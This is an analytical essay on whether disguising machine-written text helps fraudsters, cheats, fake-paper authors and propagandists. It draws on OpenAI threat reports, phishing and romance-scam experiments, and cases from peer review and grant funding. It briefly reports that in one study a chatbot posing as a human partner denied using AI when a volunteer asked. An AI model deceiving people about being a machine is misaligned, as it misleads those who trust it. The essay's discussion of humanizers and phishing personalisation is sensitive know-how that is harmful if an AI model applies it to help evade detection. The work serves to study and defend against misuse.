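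An associate editor of a scientific journal reports in Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* having handled, over several months, more than 20 manuscripts that looked like new research but turned out to be AI rewrites of published studies. Their structure, methods and even figures and tables closely followed the originals. A plagiarism checker missed the copying because it compares wording. Genuine manuscripts typically share 10–15% of their text with earlier publications, through stock phrases and standard descriptions of methods, but the rewrites shared only 2–5%.

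The rewriting evaded a text-matching program, but the journal did not run an AI-text classifier. A classifier might have flagged the manuscripts, so the authors would have needed to disguise them from it as well. The editor caught the manuscripts by noticing their resemblance to the originals, which rewording does not hide. The unusually low overlap could also be a warning sign. Such fakes do the most harm to the researchers whose work reappears under someone else's name, followed by the editors and reviewers who spend time on them.

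The humanizer that caused a dispute in July 2026 was designed for "papers and grant applications" by Jie Ding, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Minnesota. According to its page on GitHub, a software-sharing site, the tool matches the author's own style and removes traces of AI without changing the meaning. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told reporters that it wasn't sophisticated. In a first test, his company's classifier identified most, but not all, of the AI-generated language in the tool's output, and Pangram was already working on a version aimed at humanizers. Spero has a product to sell, but authors who rely on the tool have reason to take his assessment seriously.

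Scientists disagreed about the tool. Francisco Maria Calisto, a health informatics researcher at the University of Lisbon, called it the best he had used. He used it mainly for emails and software documentation, where few people would object. Miguel Angel Blazquez Rodriguez, a plant biologist in Valencia, called it deception. Cassidy Sugimoto, an information scientist, feared that it would harm science, and she and other critics worried that the tool would tempt more researchers to use AI without declaring it.

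In his defence, Ding argues that people should judge the tool and its users separately, and that failing to disclose AI help where a journal requires it is misconduct however the author produced the text. He also changed the tool's page, which now says that it "enhances clarity and tone" instead of that it removes common traces of AI, and added a note that using the tool doesn't release authors from the duty to disclose.

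His distinction holds for a scientist who declares the help and wants readable English. But once an author has told the journal about the AI, removing its traces is useful only for style. The feature is much more useful to an author who hasn't told the journal. Changing the description doesn't alter that, and a disclosure note can't stop anyone who has already decided to ignore the journal's rule. Whether the tool does more good than harm depends on which group uses it more, which download counts wouldn't show.

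### Peer review

A reviewer who has a chatbot write their review saves several hours of unpaid work. A venue's rules may forbid this, allow AI only for polishing, or require the reviewer to declare it. The paper's author loses an expert's judgement, and the editor decides in the mistaken belief that an expert assessed the paper.

Some people think the rule itself is the mistake. Ansari considers the view that editors should judge a review by its quality rather than by how much of it a human typed, and finds it plausible but under-examined. The case for this view has become stronger as models have improved. If a chatbot finds a real error in a proof, the author and the journal both benefit, no matter who signed the report.

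Editors ask for several reviews to get independent opinions. If three reviewers give the manuscript to the same model, the editor may receive one opinion three times without knowing it. An editor who wanted the model's view could have asked for it directly and weighed it accordingly. Disguising the reviews takes away that choice, which is an added harm even when the reviews are good.

Enforcing such rules is difficult. The journal editor who found the fake papers also strongly suspected that AI had reviewed one of the editor's own manuscripts, but suspicion alone gives an author weak grounds for a complaint. Reviews can be short, and short text is harder to classify. Where the rules allow polishing, a flagged review may still be the reviewer's own honest opinion, with only the English tidied by a model. One 2026 paper on the subject has its conclusion as its title, *Policies Permitting LLM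 Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*.

### Grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, forbids applications that AI has substantially written. *China Science Daily* mentions a researcher who used AI to apply for 40 grants at once. The time it took to write a serious application used to limit how many one person could submit, but a chatbot removes that limit. The extra applications burden the scientists who have to read them and the rivals who wrote their own.

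Disguising the prose wouldn't have helped that researcher much, because 40 applications would have drawn attention however they were written. A humanizer is more useful to someone who submits one or two machine-written applications and wants them to look like everyone else's. The public may lose little from this if the proposed research is sound and the applicant can carry it out. But if the applicant has no real plan, the disguise could help divert money from someone who does.

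Applicants who use a humanizer to hide that they broke the rule may also be in more trouble than those who break it openly. Michael Lauer, the former NIH official who called this kind of evasion serious misconduct, said that trying to cover something up is worse than the violation itself. Researchers apply to the same few funders throughout their careers, so they have more reason than students to worry that a later check will detect disguised text that passes now.

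### Compared with paying a ghostwriter

Students could buy essays long before chatbots existed. An essay that a ghostwriter wrote without AI will usually pass an AI-text classifier, because a person wrote it. If the 200 cheats in the worked example had all bought human-written essays, the classifier would have flagged about two of them, fewer than the eight humanizer users it caught. A classifier therefore can't stop a student who is willing to pay a ghostwriter. At best, it makes the cheaper method, disguising AI text, risky enough that some cheats hire ghostwriters instead and others do their own work.

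Disguising machine-written essays can be much cheaper than hiring a ghostwriter. If a ghostwriter spends four hours on a 1,000-word essay at $10 an hour, a modest wage in a rich country, the essay costs $40 before any agency takes a share. In June 2026, a Boing Boing shop advertisement, *ChatGPT writes it, this $40 tool makes it sound like you did* (2026), offered lifetime access to a humanizer for $39.99, supposedly reduced from $1,080. A student could disguise a whole degree's worth of essays for about the price of one ghostwritten essay, though the tool may well stop working before then.

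Reach matters at least as much as price. At four hours an essay, a ghostwriter can finish about ten in a working week, so supplying all 200 cheats in the same week would take twenty ghostwriters. A chatbot and a humanizer can serve them all the night before the deadline. The student doesn't have to find a ghostwriter, explain the assignment or trust a stranger who could later reveal the arrangement. Advertising also brings the tools to students who weren't looking for them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* that GPTZero, best known for its classifier, also sells software that can write a full paper with citations in seconds, and that a marketer promoted it to students on TikTok through an invented teaching assistant.

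AI can make cheating easier without making it more common. Packback's *Generation AI* (2026), a vendor's survey of nearly 700 American college students, found that rates of academic dishonesty were in line with historical ones. If that is right, many of the students who now paste in a chatbot's answer would once have copied a friend's, and chatbots have changed how students cheat more than how many do. The survey is small and relies on students to report their own cheating truthfully, so it can't settle whether cheating has increased. The rise from 3% to 12% among British undergraduates doesn't settle it either, because a survey that counts only AI text can't show how many of those students previously cheated in other ways.

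## Disguised text in scams, fake reviews and job applications

Fraudsters usually have less to gain than students from evading an AI-text classifier, though how much less depends on what the victims think they are paying for. A university may fail a student because a chatbot wrote the essay, but fraud is illegal whoever wrote the words. The people and software trying to stop fraud mostly look for signs of it, such as a forged sender's address, an account with a bad history or an urgent request for money.

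### From the first text message to the payment

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for fraud and publishes some of the cases. It divides a scam into the "ping" (contacting the target), the "zing" (making the target excited or afraid) and the "sting" (taking the money).

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes an investment scam that probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write text messages, which they sent in bulk to American phone numbers. The messages invited people to join WhatsApp groups with names similar to a real investment firm's. Anyone who joined, as one OpenAI investigator did, soon saw half a dozen accounts chatting about investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had prepared the entire conversation in Chinese and translated it in one block. Eventually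 the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

A phone network can block this scam's bulk texts, WhatsApp can ban its groups, the target can become suspicious, and a bank can question the transfer. Any of these can stop the scam before anyone pays, and none requires knowing whether a machine wrote the messages. WhatsApp did ban the groups, and the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false reports.

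The invitation would have been almost as effective if software had flagged it to the targets as machine-written, since real companies also send machine-written marketing. A flag would have done more damage to the staged conversation, which worked only if the target believed that six people were behind the six accounts. But a classifier can't determine how many people are behind a set of accounts, and it would also flag six real investors who used a chatbot to translate their messages.

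Scammers can't hide machine authorship from the company whose model they use. OpenAI, for example, can see its users' requests, so it doesn't need a classifier to know where the text came from. But it still has to work out which users are scammers, often with help from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams from Cambodia. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp.

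OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that machine-written content wasn't the decisive factor in the scams and influence campaigns it covers. In one scam, a fake dating agency bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a receptionist, then to staff on Telegram who demanded larger and larger payments. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was a key reason people responded. If so, banning the agency's advertising account would have hurt the scam more than labelling its text as machine-written.

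### Removing the long dashes

Some scammers do try to hide their use of AI. In the October 2025 cases, OpenAI found that a scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove em dashes, the long dashes that many people associate with its writing, or had apparently deleted them by hand before publishing. OpenAI suggests the scammers may have been reacting to bans or to online discussion of the signs of AI writing.

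Nothing in the case suggests that they had to get past a classifier, and removing dashes would be a poor way to do so because it changes only one of many patterns. It makes more sense as a way to fool people, who may know only one or two signs of machine-written text and stop looking if they don't find them.

Even with people, disguising the text has limited benefit. For the scam to work, a target who no longer suspects that ChatGPT wrote the messages must still believe a stranger who promises profits without risk. Targets can also see that something is wrong without identifying the author. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) reports that in an earlier romance and investment scam from Cambodia, some targets told the scammers that they had recognised a scam or wanted to be left alone.

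### What mail filters and messaging platforms examine

According to Adaptive Security, a security company, a mail filter scores how likely a message is to be unwanted. It checks the reputation of the sending server and whether the message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, three standards for verifying that an email comes from the domain it names. It analyses the text, links and attachments. The score also depends on how fast the sender is sending mail, how old the domain is and how recipients have responded before.

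Some filters may also consider machine authorship, which isn't on that list. TrulyInbox, which sells a service for getting marketing email into inboxes, says that filters in 2026 also try to identify text from language models. It doesn't name any filter that does this or give evidence of how much the result counts.

Two findings suggest that whether a machine wrote an email has so far had little effect on whether filters block it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, copied the text of real spam for the control group of an experiment, and email clients sometimes blocked it. The researchers changed the wording until every client they tested let it through, so the filters were evidently responding to wording typical of spam. The same paper cites Opara and colleagues, who found that phishing emails written by GPT-4o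 could get past the filters of major email providers. Opara and colleagues also built a test based on writing style that was 96% accurate. The emails therefore had a recognisable style, but the providers' filters either didn't check for it or didn't give it enough weight.

Messaging platforms often can't read the text they carry. WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that only the participants can read them, and the company has to rely on other evidence, such as user reports, group names and how an account behaves. A classifier could run on the recipient's phone, but only if the recipient wanted one.

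Recipients need to know whether a message is a scam, so asking a language model that directly is more useful than asking whether a machine wrote the message. Rewriting a scam to seem human doesn't remove the request for money. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It classified 97% of them correctly and flagged no legitimate ones. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them.

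### How much malicious email is machine-written

The most careful measurement comes from researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, who worked with the email security company Barracuda to analyse hundreds of thousands of unsolicited and malicious emails it had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Emails from before ChatGPT's release were almost certainly human-written, so the researchers used them to measure how often their classifiers gave false alarms. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam. The share was 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get an employee to send money.

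Other companies' figures for the share of phishing that involves AI range from under 5% to 86%. The training company Hoxhunt found that AI-generated phishing made up less than 5% of attacks for most of 2025, then rose to 56% in December and fell slightly in early 2026, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026). KnowBe4, a competitor, reports 86%, but counts campaigns with "some sort of use of AI", according to ThreatCluster. That could include campaigns in which people wrote the emails and used AI for something else.

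| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda and university researchers | Spam with machine-written text | April 2025 | 51% |
| Barracuda and university researchers | Business email compromise with machine-written text | April 2025 | 14% |
| Hoxhunt | AI-generated phishing | Most of 2025 | Under 5% |
| Hoxhunt | AI-generated phishing | December 2025 | 56% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing campaigns with any use of AI | Six months before its 2026 report | 86% |

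Hoxhunt's jump is hard to interpret because a few large campaigns over the winter holidays could have caused much of it, and a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

The 51% includes only emails that a classifier recognised as machine-written, so at least half of all spammers' messages were either undisguised or badly disguised. The spammers seem to have used AI for other purposes. Barracuda found that machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human ones, but conveyed about the same urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which could help them evade filters that look for copies of known spam, though such filters don't check whether a machine wrote the text.

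An invented example shows why a mail provider would hesitate to block machine-written text. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emails, 400 of them spam, and machines wrote 51% of the spam and 20% of the wanted mail. A perfect classifier of machine-written text would flag 204 spam emails and 120 wanted ones. Blocking all of these would lose a fifth of the wanted mail and still let 196 spam emails through. Machine authorship could add a little to a spam score, but such a weak signal would do spammers little harm.

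### Whether machine-written phishing works better

Phishing emails try to get the recipient to click a link or give up a password, and spear phishing emails use personal details about the recipient to do it. Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. The participants had signed up for what they thought was a study of targeted marketing emails. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when people could correct the system's work.

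The AI and expert emails had equal click rates, but each group had only about 25 people, so one click changed a group's rate by four percentage points. The AI emails also used more personal information, such as the recipient's recent projects. The equal rates therefore don't show that the model wrote as persuasively as the experts, since better research may have made up for weaker writing.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that tested the effects of writing and personalisation separately. The researchers sent test emails to more than 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For the personalised emails, open-weight models running on the researchers' own computers summarised web search results about each recipient and wrote the message. A security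 researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, machine-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised, machine-written | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the third row because it divides by emails sent.) For generic emails, it made almost no difference whether a person or a model wrote the text. Personalisation made a large difference, though smaller than the near-tripling of the click rate that the paper claims. Most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and people without such information clicked less. Among those with public information, about 6% clicked on a generic email, so personalisation nearly doubled the rate.

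The human-written personalised emails did best, but there were only 99 of them, so their true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. At seven minutes per email, the researcher spent about half an hour for each click, while the models' emails cost about three cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The models were weaker than those available in late 2026, so the human lead has probably shrunk.

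*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) similarly found that models could write personalised emails from social media data. Language-model judges rated 75% to 92% of these emails as personalised, depending on the model, compared with 8.6% of real phishing emails. The paper attributes the difference mainly to the social media context, not to fluent writing alone.

Recipients in these experiments weren't told that a machine had written the email, so the results don't directly measure how many clicks a phisher would lose if people recognized machine-written emails. The larger experiment gives a rough upper limit. If every recipient ignored the machine-written emails, the phisher could switch to the human-written template, which about 5% of people with public information clicked on, and would lose about half of the campaign's clicks. The actual loss would be smaller, since many people would still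 click on a machine-written conference invitation if they wanted to attend. The spam filter also whitelisted the sending server, so the click rates don't show how many of these emails would normally arrive.

Business email compromise depends more on text, because the message often has no link or attachment for a filter to inspect. It may only ask an employee to reply or make a routine payment. Such conversational attacks made up 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026). But real executives also have chatbots write their emails, so flagging an email as machine-written would hardly discredit the request. Phoning the executive before paying would stop the fraud even if the email sounded human.

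### When the victim thinks someone cares

Romance scams have more to lose from detection, because victims pay partly out of affection for a person they believe exists. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficking victims forced to work in guarded compounds. About 87% of the staff in one division found targets and built relationships with them by text, and senior staff then took over to extract the money. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. The compounds hadn't fully automated the relationships, partly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

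The researchers then tested whether a language model could do the work alone. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed to be human, one of whom was the model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed it for the model and four for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the model more.

The test was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, which might account for some of the difference. Still, some volunteers wondered whether the model was a machine, usually because it knew so much, and nearly all of them accepted a simple excuse. One volunteer asked whether the partner was using AI to reply and believed the denial.

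A fully automated romance scam could therefore lose most of its income if victims became convinced that they weren't talking to a person. Suspicion alone might not be enough, since victims would ask the scammer for reassurance. A warning from software or a relative might work better. Such a warning would be less effective against today's scam compounds, because a real worker could admit to using ChatGPT to translate and offer to prove that they exist. Insiders said workers already use face-swapping software for short video calls.

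These conversations did not have to pass an authorship check. The researchers had a model write 250 examples and ran them through three moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The tools flagged some, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment. They are designed to detect abuse and openly criminal content, and a scammer's questions about the victim's day contain neither. An AI-text classifier might have flagged the machine-written half of such a conversation, but it would also flag an honest person's translated messages.

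### Fake reviews

A fake review earns money by persuading shoppers to buy. The seller or a hired broker gets the text, posts it from an account that looks like a customer's, and hopes the marketplace's filters leave it up long enough to work. The marketplace could include an authorship check in those filters, since it sees every review before shoppers do and can remove one without giving much explanation.

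A single review provides very little text for such a check, but a marketplace can examine together all the reviews from one account, or from a group of accounts that praise the same products. It can combine the results with purchase records, payment details and the timing of the reviews.

US and British laws against fake reviews depend on whether a review reflects a real customer's experience, which an AI-text classifier doesn't detect. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and it gives AI-generated fake reviews as an example. Since April 2025, British law has banned fake reviews and required websites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. Under either law, a customer who has a chatbot describe a real experience with a vacuum cleaner hasn't written a fake review.

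It is difficult to measure how common fake reviews are by running a classifier on a marketplace, because the result would include honest customers who used AI to help with their spelling and leave out fakes written by people. Undisguised machine-written fakes would be the easiest to count, so a fall in the number could mean less fraud or better disguise.

Fake reviews also influence shoppers through their star ratings. Suppose a product has 40 honest reviews with an average of 3.5 stars, and the seller adds 20 fake five-star reviews. The average rises to 4.0, even if no shopper reads the fake reviews. If the marketplace recognises the text as machine-written and removes the reviews, the seller loses the gain and perhaps the accounts that posted them. If it only labels the reviews, their text may become less convincing, but their stars still count towards the average.

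How much a classifier would reduce the value of fake reviews therefore depends on what the marketplace does with flagged reviews. Removing all machine-written reviews could make undisguised fakes worthless, which would give sellers a strong reason to disguise them or hire people to write them. It would also remove honest reviews by customers who used a chatbot. Among the frauds covered here, evading a classifier could matter most for fake reviews, but only on a marketplace that runs one and acts on the result.

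### Job applications and false professional identities

Some criminals pretend to be employers. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a network that advertised well-paid remote work, such as $300 a day plus bonuses. "Mentors" then trained recruits to write 25 to 35 five-star reviews a day for what were probably fake luxury-brand websites. The recruits saw their supposed earnings rise, but had to pay an "activation fee" before they could withdraw any. The scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate between Urdu and English. Recognising that their messages were machine-translated would have done little to expose them, but the demand that workers pay their employer should have been enough.

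Some scammers pretend to be professionals. One network described in OpenAI's 2026 report invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to scams. It used ChatGPT to write replies in the style of a lawyer and to forge a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Real lawyers use chatbots too, so flagging the replies as machine-written would not prove fraud. A client could find out more by looking the lawyer up in the official register. Fake LinkedIn profiles similarly supported an invented consultancy, probably run from China, that contacted American officials.

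A third group pretends to be job applicants. In the best-known cases, North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send their wages home. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* includes deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases. The October edition mentions a Russian-speaking malware developer who used ChatGPT to automate job applications, among other routine tasks.

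A fraudulent applicant has to get through the written application, one or more interviews and an identity check before being paid. An employer could run an authorship check on the application, but it would also flag many honest people who had help with a cover letter, and it would do little to stop the fraudster. If 200 applications normally lead to ten interviews and half of employers start rejecting machine-written applications, the fraudster can get back to ten interviews by sending 400, which takes little extra effort with automation.

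Disguising the text might save the fraudster those extra applications, but it wouldn't help later, when the employer has to see a face, check a document and send a laptop to an address. Those checks are a much bigger threat than a classifier to an applicant who is lying about who they are.

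## Disguised text in disinformation campaigns

A covert influence operation tries to change what people think while hiding who is behind it. The operator needs something to publish, accounts or websites that seem to belong to other people, a way to reach an audience, and readers who believe what they read. Language models have made text cheap to produce. Whether disguising that text is worthwhile depends on who would otherwise reject it.

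### Four places to stop a campaign

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes four stages that a campaign using a language model has to get through, each of which offers a chance to stop it. The last column of the table applies these stages to AI-text classifiers.

| Stage | What the operator needs | Ways to stop it | What recognising machine text adds |
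|---|---|---|---|
| Model construction | A model that writes convincingly | Limits on data and hardware | Nothing yet, because there is no text |
| Model access | An account with a provider, or a copy of the model | Stricter usage rules | Nothing, because the provider can see what its model wrote |
| Dissemination | Accounts, websites, an audience | Proof that each user is a person, cooperation between platforms and AI companies | A reason to remove a text or examine an account |
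| Belief | Readers who accept the message | Media literacy, tools for readers | A warning, if readers see it and care |

A classifier can therefore interrupt a campaign only while the text is spreading or when somebody reads it.

Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to make campaigns harder to discover. Investigators often find fake accounts because the accounts all paste the same text, but a model can word every post differently. An operator doesn't need a humanizer for that, since those investigators look for repetition, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Goldstein and colleagues also thought platforms would struggle to tell whether a campaign used a language model unless the model's developer helped. Classifiers have since made this much easier for long articles, but not for posts of a sentence or two.

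### Three operations that used ChatGPT

OpenAI can read what disinformation operators ask ChatGPT to do, so its threat reports give an unusually close view of how they work. In February 2026, OpenAI described accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user, writing in Russian, used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments in English. X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar then posted the comments as their own.

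OpenAI found that a single prompt had produced seven tweets, six of which appeared on six different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are too few to show what drives reach, but machine authorship can't explain the difference, because all six were machine-written. OpenAI could link the tweets to one prompt because it had the prompt. A classifier couldn't have shown that link, and would have had only a few dozen words of each tweet to judge.

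Another operator, probably in Russia, had more reason to disguise the text because it had to get past editors. The operator used ChatGPT to write long articles on African politics that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. News sites in several African countries published them, many under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no trace of the man in Norwegian research records. His photograph matched a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site.

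The operator sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes and to write like a human journalist. Somebody had deleted the dashes from an article on a Ghanaian site, which left the text garbled. The articles were long and only superficially disguised, so an editor with a good classifier might well have caught them. The editor would then have had to decide whether to reject them for AI use, since genuine contributors use chatbots too. Checking the university's records would have exposed Godsin whether a person or a chatbot had written the prose. OpenAI's investigation began with a tip from Meta.

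The third user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on local machines.

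OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, but it found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, mostly in posts that nobody had responded to. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. According to another status report, the campaign made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. The operators had hidden their models from OpenAI, but they exposed the campaign by using ChatGPT to edit their reports.

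### Copied articles and unwitting staff

Some operators copy their main material instead of generating it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A classifier would probably have correctly labelled most of them as human-written.

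A mistranslation gave the operators away. An article about Germany's "traffic-light" coalition, named after its parties' colours, called it the "Svetofor coalition", from the word for traffic light in Russian and several related languages. The operators were hiding their nationality, and a humanizer wouldn't necessarily have removed the traces of Russian from their prose.

Machine text mattered even less to an operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators ran a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, which posed as a research platform on the region's relations with India. They recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published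 was original research by these employees. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material that stays on one platform and fails to spread) to 6. The table gives its ratings for operations it reported between October 2025 and October 2026.

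| Operation | Rating | What ChatGPT wrote | How the material reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign on US tariffs and technology | 1 | Short comments | Fake accounts on X |
| Chinese campaign on the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong | 2 | Posts in bulk | Fake accounts, mostly on X |
| "Stop News", Russian campaign on Africa and Ukraine | 2 | Articles, posts, video scripts | Its own sites and channels; 172 followers on its main X account |
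| Burke Institute | Low 3 | Promotional posts | Its own accounts; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Rybar | High 3 | Posts and comments | Established accounts, some with very large followings |
| "Manuel Godsin" | Low 4 | Long articles | African news sites |
| Campaign defending an alleged cult leader held in Argentina | Low 4 | Articles and comments | Argentine news sites, fake Facebook pages |
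| Social Research Center | 5 | Mainly internal reports | A front organisation with real local staff |

The operations with higher ratings relied on someone else's audience or credibility. This is partly true by definition, because the scale gives a 4 to material that reaches mainstream media. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Still, if machine-written prose were holding campaigns back, Godsin's articles should have done worse.

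More seriously, OpenAI can report only on people who used ChatGPT. Operators careful enough to avoid it may also be better at the rest of their work.

### What an operator gains from an open-weight model

An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own computers gives a provider no prompts to read and no account to close. They can use a version without safeguards and train the model further on their own side's propaganda, and they needn't add a watermark. Goldstein and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns*, a summary of their work, that propagandists would move to such models even if companies kept the best ones private.

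John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the disinformation network CopyCop with support from Russian military intelligence, according to *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the network's servers. The network probably uses modified versions of Meta's Llama 3. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russian views and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train a model on.

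Removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's model left obvious traces in its articles. One article on a supposed American news site included a note that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Another ended with a comment about how clear and concise the rewrite was meant to be. An operator worried about classifiers would have deleted those sentences. CopyCop's model was small and is now old, so an operator starting today could expect fewer such mistakes.

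Recorded Future traced the network's new sites through shared servers, batches of web addresses registered together, and 43 throwaway email addresses, even though the network ran its model privately. Using a humanizer would not have removed any of this evidence.

Many operators still choose ChatGPT, perhaps because it is better or easier to use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese groups that used it to attack American technology policy and the building of data centres, although China produces excellent open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT.

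### Newspapers without reporters

CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, including at least 141 that posed as French news outlets and 94 aimed at Germany's election. They mostly publish real news reworded by a model. The operators occasionally plant a fabrication among these articles, such as a forged letter that supposedly proved Ukraine's president was paying journalists to attack Donald Trump.

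The machine-written articles make each site look like a working newspaper, but they seldom attract readers. In 2024 the CopyCop network registered 120 sites in three days and used more than 1,000 invented author profiles, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. Its new machine-written articles got little or no circulation on social media at first, and people probably wrote its targeted stories. The network registered 35 American-themed sites in January 2025, but only six had carried an original fabrication or been mentioned on social media when Recorded Future wrote its later report. The company still rates the network's impact as significant, because pro-Russian influencers regularly get a lot of genuine engagement for the planted stories.

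A classifier is useful here because a site with hundreds of articles provides far more text than a tweet. It can establish with confidence that a machine wrote nearly everything on the site. That alone wouldn't distinguish a propagandist from an ordinary content farm. But if the site lists dozens of local reporters and a machine wrote all their articles, its operators are lying about who works there. Disguising the articles would remove this clue, but investigators would still have the servers and registration records.

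### Thousands of comments from one author

A flood of comments can make a view look popular even if nobody finds any single comment persuasive. Two campaigns mainly deceived readers about how many people were posting. The campaign for Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader, told its workers to post 20 times a day from each fake account, often under articles that the campaign had also written. The group that argued against data centres posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

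The same method could work on a government that invites public comments on a new rule. The rejected plan against Takaichi included using fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to send complaints to Japanese politicians. One possible measure, which Goldstein and colleagues list but do not endorse, is for bodies that rely on public input to reduce their exposure to misleading machine text.

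Filtering fake comments out of a public consultation is hard because ordinary citizens also use chatbots to write to officials. In a hypothetical consultation, an agency receives 2,000 genuine comments, 600 of them machine-written, and 8,000 fake comments from a single operator. Identical fakes would be easy to group together, but the operator can use a model to make each one different. The agency deletes everything its classifier flags. The classifier catches 90% of undisguised machine text and 4% of disguised machine text, and it never flags human writing.

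| Agency's approach | Genuine comments left | Fake comments left | Share that is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| Classifier, fakes undisguised | 1,460 | 800 | 35% |
| Classifier, fakes disguised | 1,460 | 7,680 | 84% |

In this example, disguise leaves the agency worse off than if it had no classifier, because most of the deleted comments come from honest people who saw no reason to hide their use of a chatbot. But this result depends on the agency counting comments and deleting flagged ones. An agency looking for new arguments would learn little from the fake comments and could ignore them with little loss. Checking that each comment comes from a different real person would also address the deception itself, though it would make commenting anonymously harder.

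### Whether anyone changes their mind

Language models can persuade people who engage with them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a chatbot conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale in another set of American experiments.

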